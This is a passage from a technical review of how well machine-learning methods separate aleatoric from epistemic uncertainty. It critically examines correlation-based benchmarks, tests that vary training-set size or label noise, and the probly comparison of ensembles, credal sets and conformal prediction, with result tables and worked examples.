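| Input | Members' predictions | True probabilities | Noise | Spread | Bias | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0 | 1.204 |
| B | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.325 | 0 | 0.551 | 0.876 |

On input A, the members' errors cancel in the central prediction, so the bias is 0. On input B the members agree on a wrong answer, and their whole avoidable loss is bias. (Alamri and colleagues take the divergence in the opposite direction, which gives a bias of 0.751 for the same input.)

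Mucsányi and colleagues treat the spread as the epistemic term and use the annotator distribution as p*. They then compute the rank correlation between each model's spread and the noise, which is the entropy of the human labels. They regard this correlation as unavoidable. It was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10.

In reply to the objection, the researchers conclude that the decomposition formulas, not the dataset, cause the severe correlations. On ImageNet, the correlations between the two estimates were 0.78 or more, far above the unavoidable 0.45. The gap was larger for SWAG on CIFAR-10, where the correlation was above 0.99 for the two estimates and 0.39 for the human entropy and the spread.

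### How reliable is the reference value?

The reply depends on excluding bias from epistemic uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty is what more data or a better model could remove, it includes bias. Paplhám and colleagues propose regret as a measure, and its average over the members equals the spread plus the bias.

The bias correlates more strongly with the human entropy than the spread does. Mucsányi and colleagues report correlations between the bias and the human entropy of 0.45 to 0.52 on ImageNet and above 0.59 on CIFAR-10 for every distributional method. They consider the ImageNet values low enough for estimates to separate the bias from the human entropy in principle, but on CIFAR-10 they see a limit to this separation that no choice of estimates could overcome.

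Overconfidence may partly explain the strong correlation. Suppose a network gives every image a central prediction of (0.99, 0.01). The bias is 0 on an image whose true probabilities are also (0.99, 0.01), but 1.61 on one with true probabilities of (0.5, 0.5). The bias is then largest on the most ambiguous images.

Measurement error makes the reference value uncertain too. The human entropies come from a limited number of raters, and about half of the ImageNet values are zeros that no rater checked. The spread comes from the model under test and only approximates how much networks trained on new datasets would vary. Such errors usually lower a correlation. For example, suppose the true quantities have a correlation of 0.7, and each measurement has a correlation of 0.8 with its true quantity. If the errors are independent, the measured correlation is about 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.45.

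The reference value could also be too high. It is the correlation between an epistemic estimate and human ambiguity, which condition 2 requires to be low. If a model's spread wrongly increases with ambiguity, this supposedly unavoidable correlation rises. Mucsányi and colleagues take the shallow ensemble's low value as a sign that its epistemic estimate is already quite well disentangled. But the same number cannot measure both the quality of the estimate and the correlation imposed by the dataset.

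Even if 0.45 is the true correlation, the size of the excess is a poor guide to the quality of the estimates. The table shows the best that both estimates could achieve at once, assuming that all the quantities are normally distributed.

| Correlation between the estimates | Each estimate with the right quantity | Each estimate with the wrong quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
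| 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Two estimates with a correlation of 0.78 could thus both be very accurate. At 0.99, each could still measure its own quantity fairly well, but it would measure the other almost as well. The two estimates would then rank the images almost identically, so a user could not use them to decide which images need more labels.

The 2024 results are therefore the strongest evidence against the methods with correlations close to 1. Even the bias figures on CIFAR-10 are far below 0.99. For methods near 0.78 on ImageNet, the test does not show whether the estimates are bad or the images that confuse people are also hard to learn.

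### Is a low correlation a success?

Mucsányi and colleagues suggest replacing the formulas with two scores from different parts of the network, the Mahalanobis distance and the plain network's entropy. On ImageNet these scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15, and the researchers call the approach promising.

The pair satisfies condition 2, but the evidence for condition 4 is limited to the severity used to fit Mahalanobis. Condition 3 is also doubtful, because the plain network's entropy correlated only moderately with human labels.

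Condition 1 requires the entropy not to react to epistemic uncertainty. If corruption raised only epistemic uncertainty, an ideal aleatoric score would detect it no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. But the worst method in that test had an AUROC of 0.675, so the plain network scored at least that. Either its entropy reacts to epistemic uncertainty or corruption also makes images more ambiguous. If corruption makes images more ambiguous, the test isn't a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty for Mahalanobis either.

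A correlation of 0.15 may even be too low. If the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet is close to 0.45, a perfect pair of estimates would also have a correlation close to 0.45.

*HybridFlow* (2025), which proposes a method for predicting numerical values, reports the correlation between the two estimates on three datasets and interprets values closer to zero as better disentanglement. This is correct only if the true quantities are uncorrelated. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) instead compares the correlation with a known true value, and finds that the estimates are not necessarily faithful even when the correlation is only slightly above that value.

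### Chest X-rays, wildfires and pulse signals

Results are less consistent in studies that use data other than ordinary photographs. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, Baur, Samek and Ma (2025) adapted the 2024 benchmark to X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR-JPG collection. Each image has labels for 14 findings, and several can be present at once, so the network makes 14 separate yes-or-no predictions. The labels can be positive, negative or uncertain, and they used the uncertain ones as a reference for aleatoric uncertainty. They tested 13 methods on a small ResNet and a small vision transformer.

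For OOD detection, they mixed unaltered X-rays with an equal number that they had damaged with noise, motion blur, covered areas and other changes. They report significant correlations between the two estimates for almost all methods and say that this confirms the 2024 finding. Their own appendix shows much weaker correlations than those on ImageNet. The table gives the results for the OOD task:

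| Rank correlation | Vision transformer | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | EDL, HET-XL | – |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Deep ensemble, shallow ensemble, dropout, SWAG, HetClassNN, masked attention | EDL, HET-XL, shallow ensemble |
| Negative | Gumbel-softmax attention (slightly) | Deep ensemble, dropout |
| Varies widely between runs | – | SWAG |

The two attention methods work only with transformers. On the X-rays with uncertain labels, the correlations were above 0.4 for the transformer and above 0.3 for the ResNet, except for SWAG on the ResNet, where there was no correlation. These results support the claim that the two estimates are usually related, but not that they are nearly identical. With a thousand images, even a correlation of 0.1 would be statistically significant.

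The results for EDL are also not comparable with the others. In their version of EDL for yes-or-no questions, Baur and colleagues count the entropy of the mean prediction as aleatoric uncertainty, whereas the entropy decomposition counts it as total uncertainty. With no evidence, their formula gives an aleatoric value of 0.693, while the entropy decomposition gives 0.5.

Baur and colleagues then compared how well the two estimates detected the damaged images. On the transformer, the epistemic estimate was better for only three methods: the deep ensemble, the shallow ensemble and masked attention. On the ResNet, it was clearly better for both ensembles, EDL and HetClassNN. For many other methods, the aleatoric estimate did as well or better, as in the 2024 benchmark.

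They measure disentanglement by the difference between the two AUROCs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) likewise tests whether the theoretically recommended estimate for a task performs better than the other one. These comparisons do not assume that the true quantities are uncorrelated. But the X-ray study compared the two estimates directly only on OOD detection, and that comparison cannot show whether an epistemic score is also affected by ambiguous labels.

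*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) also found typically high correlations, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for one model. The correlation fell as the researchers gradually removed the samples with the highest total uncertainty. They take this as a sign that their models distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

The inference is weak, because removing samples by their total can lower the correlation by itself. For example, three samples with aleatoric and epistemic values of (1, 3), (3, 1) and (4, 4) have a rank correlation of 0.5. Removing the third sample, which has the highest total, lowers the correlation to −1 without changing any of the estimates.

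The question is still open for pulse signals. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight techniques on signals of the kind that smartwatches record. One task was to estimate blood pressure. In an ensemble, each member predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the means is the epistemic estimate. If two members predict 120 and 130 mmHg, each with a variance of 100, the aleatoric part is 100 and the epistemic part is 25.

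Bench and colleagues warn that earlier work found significant correlations between the two estimates. They expect some correlation, because noisy examples are less well represented in training data, but say that it should be low. They did not measure it in their own networks, leaving that to future work.

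## Testing separation by changing the training data

A high correlation between the two estimates is hard to interpret, because the true quantities may be correlated too. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one source of uncertainty at a time. If they train the same network on fewer images, epistemic uncertainty should rise while the noise in the data stays the same. If they replace some training labels at random, the noise should rise and epistemic uncertainty should, ideally, stay the same.

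### Early experiments

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, ran an early version of the first experiment. They trained dropout networks on a quarter, half and all of each of two small image collections. The networks predict the distance to each pixel in Make3D and label the pixels of street scenes in CamVid. The table shows each estimate averaged over all test pixels.

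| Training data | Make3D, aleatoric | Make3D, epistemic | CamVid, aleatoric | CamVid, epistemic (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |

"What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?" concludes that as the training set grows, the aleatoric estimate stays roughly constant while the epistemic estimate falls. The Make3D results fit this conclusion well. On CamVid, however, the aleatoric estimate rose by 47% and then fell back, while the epistemic estimate fell by only 31% overall.

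Kendall and Gal also introduced the Gaussian-logits method, an alternative to the entropy decomposition. The network predicts a mean and a variance for each raw output (logit). Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, extended the method from dropout to ensembles and other methods. As in the earlier blood-pressure example, the aleatoric part is the average of the members' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means.

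To turn either variance into a score, one draws raw outputs from a Gaussian with that variance and the members' average mean, applies the softmax, averages the probabilities and takes the entropy of the average. The two scores do not sum to the total.

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori tried this on a noisy curve and on photographs of faces that ten annotators had each labelled by emotion. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty changed with the uncertainty method, although the noise is a property of the data. Flipout, which learns a distribution for each weight, gave almost no epistemic uncertainty, even on faces it misclassified. But they judged the estimates on faces by inspecting five images and did not measure separation.

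### The disentanglement error

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, combined both experiments into one metric. (The paper first appeared as *How disentangled are your classification uncertainties?*, and the results here come from its 2026 version.) Their conditions resemble the four in the 2024 benchmark, with one change. An estimate has to be uncorrelated with the other source only when the two true quantities are uncorrelated, and the experiments are meant to create that situation.

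The first experiment used 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data. The second shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels in steps of 10%. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), a table of wine measurements, and brain recordings of people imagining one of four movements. The methods were dropout, DropConnect (which switches off single weights instead of units), Flipout and ensembles of ten networks.

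The true uncertainties are unknown, so de Jong and colleagues use the classifier's error rate in their place. In the first experiment a higher error rate stands for more epistemic uncertainty, and in the second for more aleatoric uncertainty. Let r be Pearson's correlation between the error rate and an estimate's average over the test set, with a and e for the two estimates. The uncertainty disentanglement error is

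$$\text{UDE}=\frac14\Bigl(|r_a^{\text{noise}}-1|+|r_e^{\text{size}}-1|+|r_a^{\text{size}}|+|r_e^{\text{noise}}|\Bigr)$$

The first two terms test whether each estimate follows its own source, and the last two test whether it is unaffected by the other source. A perfect pair of estimates has an error of 0. If a method used the total uncertainty as both estimates, and it followed the error rate exactly, all four correlations would be 1 and the error would be 0.5. Two estimates unrelated to anything would also get 0.5, so a method needs an error well below that to show any separation.

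The table gives the correlations on CIFAR-10, with the target in brackets. The last column is the average disentanglement error over all four datasets.

| Formula and method | Size, aleatoric (0) | Size, epistemic (1) | Noise, aleatoric (1) | Noise, epistemic (0) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, dropout | −0.876 | 0.994 | 0.933 | 0.266 | 0.460 |
| Entropy, DropConnect | −0.728 | 0.917 | 0.981 | 0.486 | 0.459 |
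| Entropy, Flipout | 0.130 | 0.899 | 0.585 | 0.484 | 0.363 |
| Entropy, ensemble | −0.902 | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.312 | 0.434 |
| Gaussian logits, dropout | −0.852 | 0.130 | 0.962 | 0.975 | 0.729 |
| Gaussian logits, DropConnect | −0.695 | 0.778 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.564 |
| Gaussian logits, Flipout | 0.453 | 0.848 | 0.751 | 0.725 | 0.507 |
| Gaussian logits, ensemble | −0.900 | 0.106 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 0.590 |

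For the ensemble with the entropy formula, the CIFAR-10 correlations give an error of (0.073 + 0.042 + 0.902 + 0.312)/4 = 0.332. The paper's main results list 0.415 for the same case, perhaps because that figure averages the errors of separate runs.

The entropy formula had the lower error in 15 of the 16 comparisons, all except DropConnect on the brain recordings. The Gaussian-logits averages are all above 0.5, partly because the formula calculates both scores from the same average raw outputs. If these are equal for two classes, both scores are 0.693 nats even when all members agree exactly. Shuffling labels makes the raw outputs more similar, which raises both scores.

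de Jong and colleagues name ensembles with the entropy formula as the best method, but their own table does not support this. Flipout has a lower average error, and the ensemble comes first on none of the four datasets.

They also trained an ensemble of three networks from scratch on ImageNet, with four training-set sizes and four noise levels. The epistemic estimate's correlation with the error rate was 0.974 in the size experiment and only 0.015 in the noise experiment, so it passed both checks. The aleatoric estimate failed the size check, with a correlation of 0.947. The 0.015 is weaker evidence than it looks, because an estimate can change and still have a correlation near zero. For example, an estimate that took the values 1, 2, 2 and 1 at four equally spaced error rates would have a correlation of exactly 0.

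### Why the aleatoric estimate moves

On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate mostly rose as the training set grew. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and found the opposite. For eleven of their twelve methods, the aleatoric estimate fell each time the training set grew, although the noise in the data had not changed. Their deep ensemble's average aleatoric estimate fell from 0.235 to 0.103 to 0.084 nats. Its epistemic estimate fell from 0.161 with 10% of the data to 0.037 with all of it. The variance of the ensemble's probabilities, which they also tried as an epistemic estimate, fell by a similar factor, from 0.0106 to 0.0025.

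Both directions are possible because a network has to learn the noise from the same limited data as everything else. Suppose 70% of people would call a certain kind of image a cat and 30% a dog, so that its true entropy is 0.611. A model that reproduces the observed shares of labels starts with an estimate that is too low and rises with more data. Its entropy is 0 after one label, because it assigns all the probability to that label, and averages 0.29 after two labels and 0.56 after ten.

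The opposite happens if a network has not learned to distinguish clear cats from clear dogs. It may give each class a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 0.693, although the true entropy is 0. With more data, it might predict 0.95 and 0.05, which lowers the entropy to 0.199. If all ensemble members give the same uncertain prediction, their disagreement is 0 and the formula counts all of their epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric.

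The training schedule probably determines which effect is stronger. De Jong and colleagues increased the number of epochs in proportion as they cut the data, so a network with 1% of the images was trained on each of them a hundred times as often. This favours memorized labels and overconfidence. They did this because, on a toy problem with a fixed number of epochs, small datasets had led to underfitting and high aleatoric estimates. Mucsányi and colleagues mention no such increase. Without one, their networks would have had far fewer weight updates on less data. The two studies also used different architectures and image augmentation, so the schedule may not be the only cause.

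Pretraining can also affect whether the aleatoric estimate rises or falls as the training set grows. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned an ensemble of three networks from the same ImageNet weights, the estimate fell with more CIFAR-10 training data, and the disentanglement error was 0.545. The epistemic estimates were very small, perhaps because all three networks started from the same weights.

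### Is a constant estimate a fair demand?

An ideal learner's aleatoric estimate would not always stay constant either. A learner that initially considers all class probabilities equally likely in a two-class problem starts with an aleatoric part of 0.5 nats, like the evidential network with no evidence. Exact Bayesian updating lowers this to 0.25 after ten identical labels, but raises it to 0.65 after five labels from each class. The estimate stays at 0.5 only on average over all the problems the learner initially considered possible.

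On any dataset, the noise estimate should move from the initial guess towards the true noise. Most CIFAR-10 images have clear labels, so the estimate should fall if the learner starts out unsure how noisy they are. The disentanglement error penalizes this fall because it counts any correlation with the error rate as a failure. A fairer test would measure whether the estimate approaches the true noise.

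A second paper called *Position* (2025), which argues that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, comes closer to such a test. It uses a numerical prediction task with about 1.2 million observations. It trains an ensemble of five networks on all of them, takes the ensemble's estimate of the noise as a reference, and measures how far the estimates of models trained on 1% of the data depart from it. The reference is still an estimate, but it is based on much more data.

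The label-noise experiment has a similar problem, because noisy labels carry less information. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a formula for a simple linear model with k uncorrelated features, n training examples, noise variance σ² and an initial variance σ₀² for each weight:

$$\text{epistemic variance}=\frac{k}{1/\sigma_0^2+n/\sigma^2}$$

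With k = 10, n = 100 and σ₀² = 1, raising the noise variance from 1 to 2 raises the epistemic variance from 0.099 to 0.196, so an epistemic estimate that stayed constant would be wrong. The effect can be much weaker in classification. In the two-class example, the mutual information is 0.035 after ten identical labels and 0.040 after an even split. A small positive correlation in the noise experiment is therefore not clear evidence of failure, but the large increases with Gaussian logits are harder to explain as correct behaviour.

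### Epistemic estimates that shrink

The requirement that epistemic uncertainty fall with more data has a firmer basis. Fellaji and colleagues prove that, with exact Bayesian inference, epistemic uncertainty measured by mutual information cannot rise on average when another label is added to the training data. A single surprising label can still raise it, but the expected change is a fall equal to the mutual information between the new label and the label to be predicted, which is never negative.

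Epistemic uncertainty should fall as training data grows, but in real networks it often doesn't. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimate rose with more data up to about a thousand images, then fell. With very little data, it was about the same for correct and incorrect predictions. In simpler fully connected networks, epistemic estimates were unusually low when large models had few training images, which is the "hole" of the title. In that hole, the estimates were worse than chance at detecting photographs of house numbers.

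The follow-up by Fellaji and colleagues measured how often the average epistemic estimate fell when they moved to the next larger training set:

| Method | MNIST (digits) | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | 91.7% | 76.7% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78.3% | 55.0% | 38.3% |
| EDL | 91.7% | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88.3% | 41.7% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 96.7% | 98.3% |

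They argue that the fault must lie in the networks' poor approximation of exact inference, not in the formula, because mutual information obeys the rule when inference is exact. This doesn't quite follow, because the proof averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and real labels may often differ from those predictions if the model's initial assumptions are poor.

The fixed number of epochs in the 2024 study by Fellaji and Pennerath may also contribute, because smaller training sets then give fewer weight updates. After few updates, the networks can all still assign nearly equal probabilities to the classes, so they disagree little. De Jong and colleagues trained longer on small subsets and found that the epistemic estimate of their ensemble fell with more data, even though they started from 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images.

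Fellaji and colleagues propose conflictual ensembles as a remedy. The training loss pulls each member slightly towards a different class, as if the data contained one fake example of that class for every twenty real ones. The members therefore disagree when there is little data, and more data overrides the pull. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for OOD detection from 0.691 to 0.742, averaged over model and dataset sizes. It did not help to predict errors. The AUROC for that task was 0.741, against 0.748 for an ordinary ensemble, and on SVHN it fell from 0.826 to 0.782. A method designed to pass the training-size test can thus pass it almost perfectly without ranking errors any better.

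### Averages and single inputs

These experiments compare averages over a test set, but a user needs to know which images to label. Suppose a test set contains one ambiguous image and one unfamiliar image, and the average epistemic estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.1 as the training set grows. One method could assign all the epistemic uncertainty to the unfamiliar image, whose estimate would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, while another could assign it all to the ambiguous image. The test cannot distinguish the two methods because their averages are identical, yet the second would lead the user to label the wrong image. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that success on a whole dataset does not guarantee separation for individual inputs.

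Several later papers use parts of the test to support a new method. *JUCAL* (2026), which recalibrates ensembles, reports that the epistemic estimate of one version fell with more data on all six datasets tested, while the aleatoric estimate usually showed no systematic decrease. *JANUS* (2026), which proposes a generative model with its own uncertainty estimates, reports that epistemic uncertainty fell by 47% as the share of the wine data used for training grew from 40% to 100%. When the researchers randomized half the labels in one region of an iris flower dataset, aleatoric uncertainty there rose by 190%. Confining the noise to one region tests whether the estimate rises in the right place. But *JANUS* reports only the estimate that was supposed to change in each test, so a single score for total uncertainty could pass both.

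The disentanglement error also ignores the size of a change. If the error rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2, an aleatoric estimate that rises from 0.500 to 0.501 to 0.502 has a correlation of −1 with it, the same as one that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9. *Not Just How Much, But Where* avoids this in its label-noise experiments on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by dividing the percentage increase in the epistemic estimate by the percentage increase in the aleatoric estimate. If the aleatoric estimate doubles and the epistemic one rises by 20%, the ratio is 0.2. The paper treats values above 0.3 as substantial contamination. This ratio still uses test-set averages, whereas *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* compares the estimates with known reference values.

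## The probly benchmark: comparing ensembles, credal sets and other representations

Nearly all the tests of disentanglement so far start from a second-order distribution. One reason Hofman and colleagues built the Python package probly was to compare second-order distributions with other representations of uncertainty. The package turns an existing model into one that outputs uncertainty estimates, and it works with several machine learning libraries. Its benchmark covers about two dozen methods.

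### Three ways to represent uncertainty

Suppose two ensemble members predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for the same image. A second-order distribution gives each prediction a weight of one half. A credal set omits the weights and can be built in two ways. The convex hull contains all mixtures of the two predictions, such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The interval version takes the lowest and highest predicted probability for each class, here 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.3, and includes every probability vector within those limits. It is larger than the convex hull because it also contains vectors that are not mixtures of the two predictions, such as (0.4, 0.5, 0.1).

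Mutual information depends on how many ensemble members make each prediction. If four of five members predict (0.9, 0.1) and one predicts (0.1, 0.9), it is 0.248 nats, compared with 0.368 for an even split. The credal set is the same in both cases, and so is its usual epistemic score, the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest, which is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. A single outlier can therefore determine the score. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) gives a reason to accept this, namely that Bayesian methods require a prior distribution, which strongly influences the resulting uncertainty.

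A conformal prediction set contains labels instead of probability vectors. Suppose the correct label had a predicted probability of at least 0.15 on 90% of held-out images. The set for a new image then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15, so a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives a set with the first two labels. If the new images come from the same source, about 90% of their sets contain the correct label. Larger sets indicate more uncertainty, but their size does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

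### Selective prediction and unfamiliar images

For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 20 epochs with each method and averaged three runs. They ranked images by total uncertainty for selective prediction and by epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection, using near and far datasets from OpenOOD for the latter. They repeated both tasks on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. The table shows areas under the accuracy curve for selective prediction and AUROCs for the near and far datasets.

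| Method | ImageNet, selective | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, selective | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.931 | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.951 |
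| Credal relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.996 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Subensemble | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.994 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| EDL | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| PostNet | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

The deep ensemble and the three credal methods each use ten networks. The credal wrapper builds the interval set, while credal ensembling builds the convex hull. The relative-likelihood method initializes its networks to favour different classes, much as conflictual ensembles do.

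In selective prediction on ImageNet, only six methods beat the single network, the best of them by 0.008. The gaps were wider in far OOD detection, where credal methods and the deep ensemble did well. But the Laplace approximation, which needs only one trained network, matched the deep ensemble on ImageNet. Training a single model took about 3 hours, and an ensemble took about 25. The ensemble members all started from the same pretrained weights, which may have limited their disagreement.

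"Near" and "far" do not describe the difficulty well here. The deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.849 on NINCO, a near dataset, which is higher than its 0.825 and 0.815 on the two far datasets. Its near average is low because it scored only 0.717 on the other near dataset, SSB-hard.

The subensemble has the same design as the shallow ensemble, which did well at OOD detection in the 2024 benchmark when scored with its best aggregator. With mutual information as its fixed score, the subensemble did worse than a single network on ImageNet and no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

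### Representation or measure?

The credal wrapper reuses the deep ensemble's ten trained networks, so its higher AUROCs cannot come from better training. They could come from the credal set or from the formula that turns the set into a score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They converted each group of predictions from six kinds of model, including ensembles and dropout networks, into both a second-order distribution and an interval credal set. They then applied three measures of epistemic uncertainty to each representation. The table gives averages over the six kinds of model and ten runs.

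| Representation | Measure | Selective, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against clothing | Ships, other sources | Ships, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.825 |
| Distribution | Variance | 0.982 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| Distribution | Wasserstein distance | 0.982 | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.851 |
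| Credal set | Entropy difference | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| Credal set | Generalized Hartley | 0.982 | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.856 |
| Credal set | Maximum mean imprecision | 0.982 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.877 | 0.846 |

The Wasserstein measure reflects how far the members' predictions lie from a common centre. Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the highest and lowest probability the credal set allows for any group of labels. The generalized Hartley measure averages the logarithm of each label group's size, weighted by the probability the credal set leaves undecided within that group.

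The choice of measure affected the scores more than the choice of representation. In the house-number test, the best scores for the two representations differ by 0.013, but scores within each representation differ by about 0.05 depending on the measure. The entropy difference did better than mutual information in both CIFAR-10 tests, which agrees with the credal wrapper's results in probly. It did worse in both ship tests, so the wrapper's advantage may not hold on other data.

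With two classes, the entropy difference is 0.693 nats for both the probability interval 0.5–1 and the interval 0–1, because each contains an even split and a certain prediction. The generalized Hartley measure, which for two classes equals the interval's width, gives 0.5 and 1. But it requires a calculation for every subset of labels. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, and the thousand classes of ImageNet have about 10³⁰¹, which makes the measure unusable there.

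Hofman and colleagues found a similar dependence when they replaced the entropy decomposition with the zero-one version. DARE, an ensemble whose members are trained to disagree away from the training data, fell from second to seventh of nine methods at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. Its AUROC dropped from 0.879 to 0.600, although the networks were the same.

### Active learning

The active learning tests used CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets. One of these, OpenML-156, is synthetic and has a million rows and five classes. The metric was again the average accuracy over the labelling rounds. For OpenML-156, the main text describes ten rounds of 1,000 labels, but an appendix lists fifteen rounds of 100. For comparison, Hofman and colleagues also used margin sampling, which selects the inputs whose two highest predicted probabilities are closest.

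On OpenML-156, a single network averaged 0.890 with margin sampling and 0.875 with random selection. The deep ensemble reached only 0.783 when selecting by epistemic uncertainty and 0.857 when selecting by total uncertainty. Dropout reached 0.655 and 0.822, respectively. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where new labels are useful. Poor epistemic estimates may also contribute, since Fellaji and Pennerath had found them uninformative with very little training data.

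On the table that describes handwritten letters, dropout with total uncertainty reached 0.963, against 0.959 for margin sampling with a single network. The paper's statement that no method beat margin sampling with a single network on either table is therefore too strong.

On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble averaged 0.843 with either kind of uncertainty, compared with 0.815 for a single network with margin sampling. The ensemble also reached 0.815 when it selected images at random, so most of this gain came from its being a better classifier. Without the random baseline, the gain would have seemed to come from the ensemble's uncertainty scores.

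### Images with several labels each

The last task uses annotator distributions to check the predicted sets directly. Hofman and colleagues trained three credal methods on MiceBone (microscope images of collagen fibres, three classes), QualityMRI (310 scans, two classes) and Synthetic (generated pictures of coloured circles and ellipses, six classes). Coverage is the share of test images whose annotator distribution lies inside the credal set. Efficiency is one minus the average width of the class intervals. The widths in the earlier example are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so its efficiency is 0.73. If annotators split (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on that image, the interval set would cover their distribution but the convex hull would not.

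The table gives interval coverage, followed by efficiency:

| Dataset | Credal ensembling | Credal wrapper | Credal relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | 3.6%, 0.877 | 2.9%, 0.862 | 4.5%, 0.843 |
| QualityMRI | 26.7%, 0.870 | 23.3%, 0.874 | 83.3%, 0.331 |
| Synthetic | 30.5%, 0.880 | 29.6%, 0.880 | 8.4%, 0.912 |

Most sets do not contain the annotator distribution. The only high coverage, 83.3%, was obtained with intervals that span two thirds of the possible range on average and on a test set of only about 60 scans.

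The MiceBone sets are too narrow for the size of the prediction errors. Credal ensembling's intervals average about 0.12 in width, while the mean prediction is off by a total variation distance of 0.22 (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions). However, part of the shortfall comes from sampling error in the annotations. MiceBone has about 15 annotations per image, so if 70% of all possible annotators would choose a class, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.12. The test is also strict when annotators are unanimous, because at least one member must give their label a probability of 0.995 or more.

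For conformal prediction, the researchers set the target coverage at 90% and calibrated on half of the test images. They also checked whether the labels in each prediction set together had at least 90% of the annotators' votes. On Synthetic, four ways of building the sets reached about 90% coverage on average, but met this stricter condition on only 61% to 64% of the images. The average can still be 90% if, for example, the sets capture all the votes on 60% of images and 75% of the votes on the rest, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9.

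Hofman and colleagues recommend a variant called APS for meeting the stricter condition and say that it clearly outperforms the others. But it had a clear lead only on MiceBone (79%, against at most 75% for the others). It tied with another variant on QualityMRI and came a close second on Synthetic. On QualityMRI, its sets contained an average of 1.81 of the two possible labels, so they ruled out very little.

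### Why the evidential methods fell behind

EDL and PostNet did worse than a single network at selective prediction in the probly benchmark, although they had led at correctness prediction in the 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues. The change of metric explains part of this reversal, because the two methods had already lost their lead in the 2024 benchmark when scored on selective prediction, which also depends on the model's accuracy.

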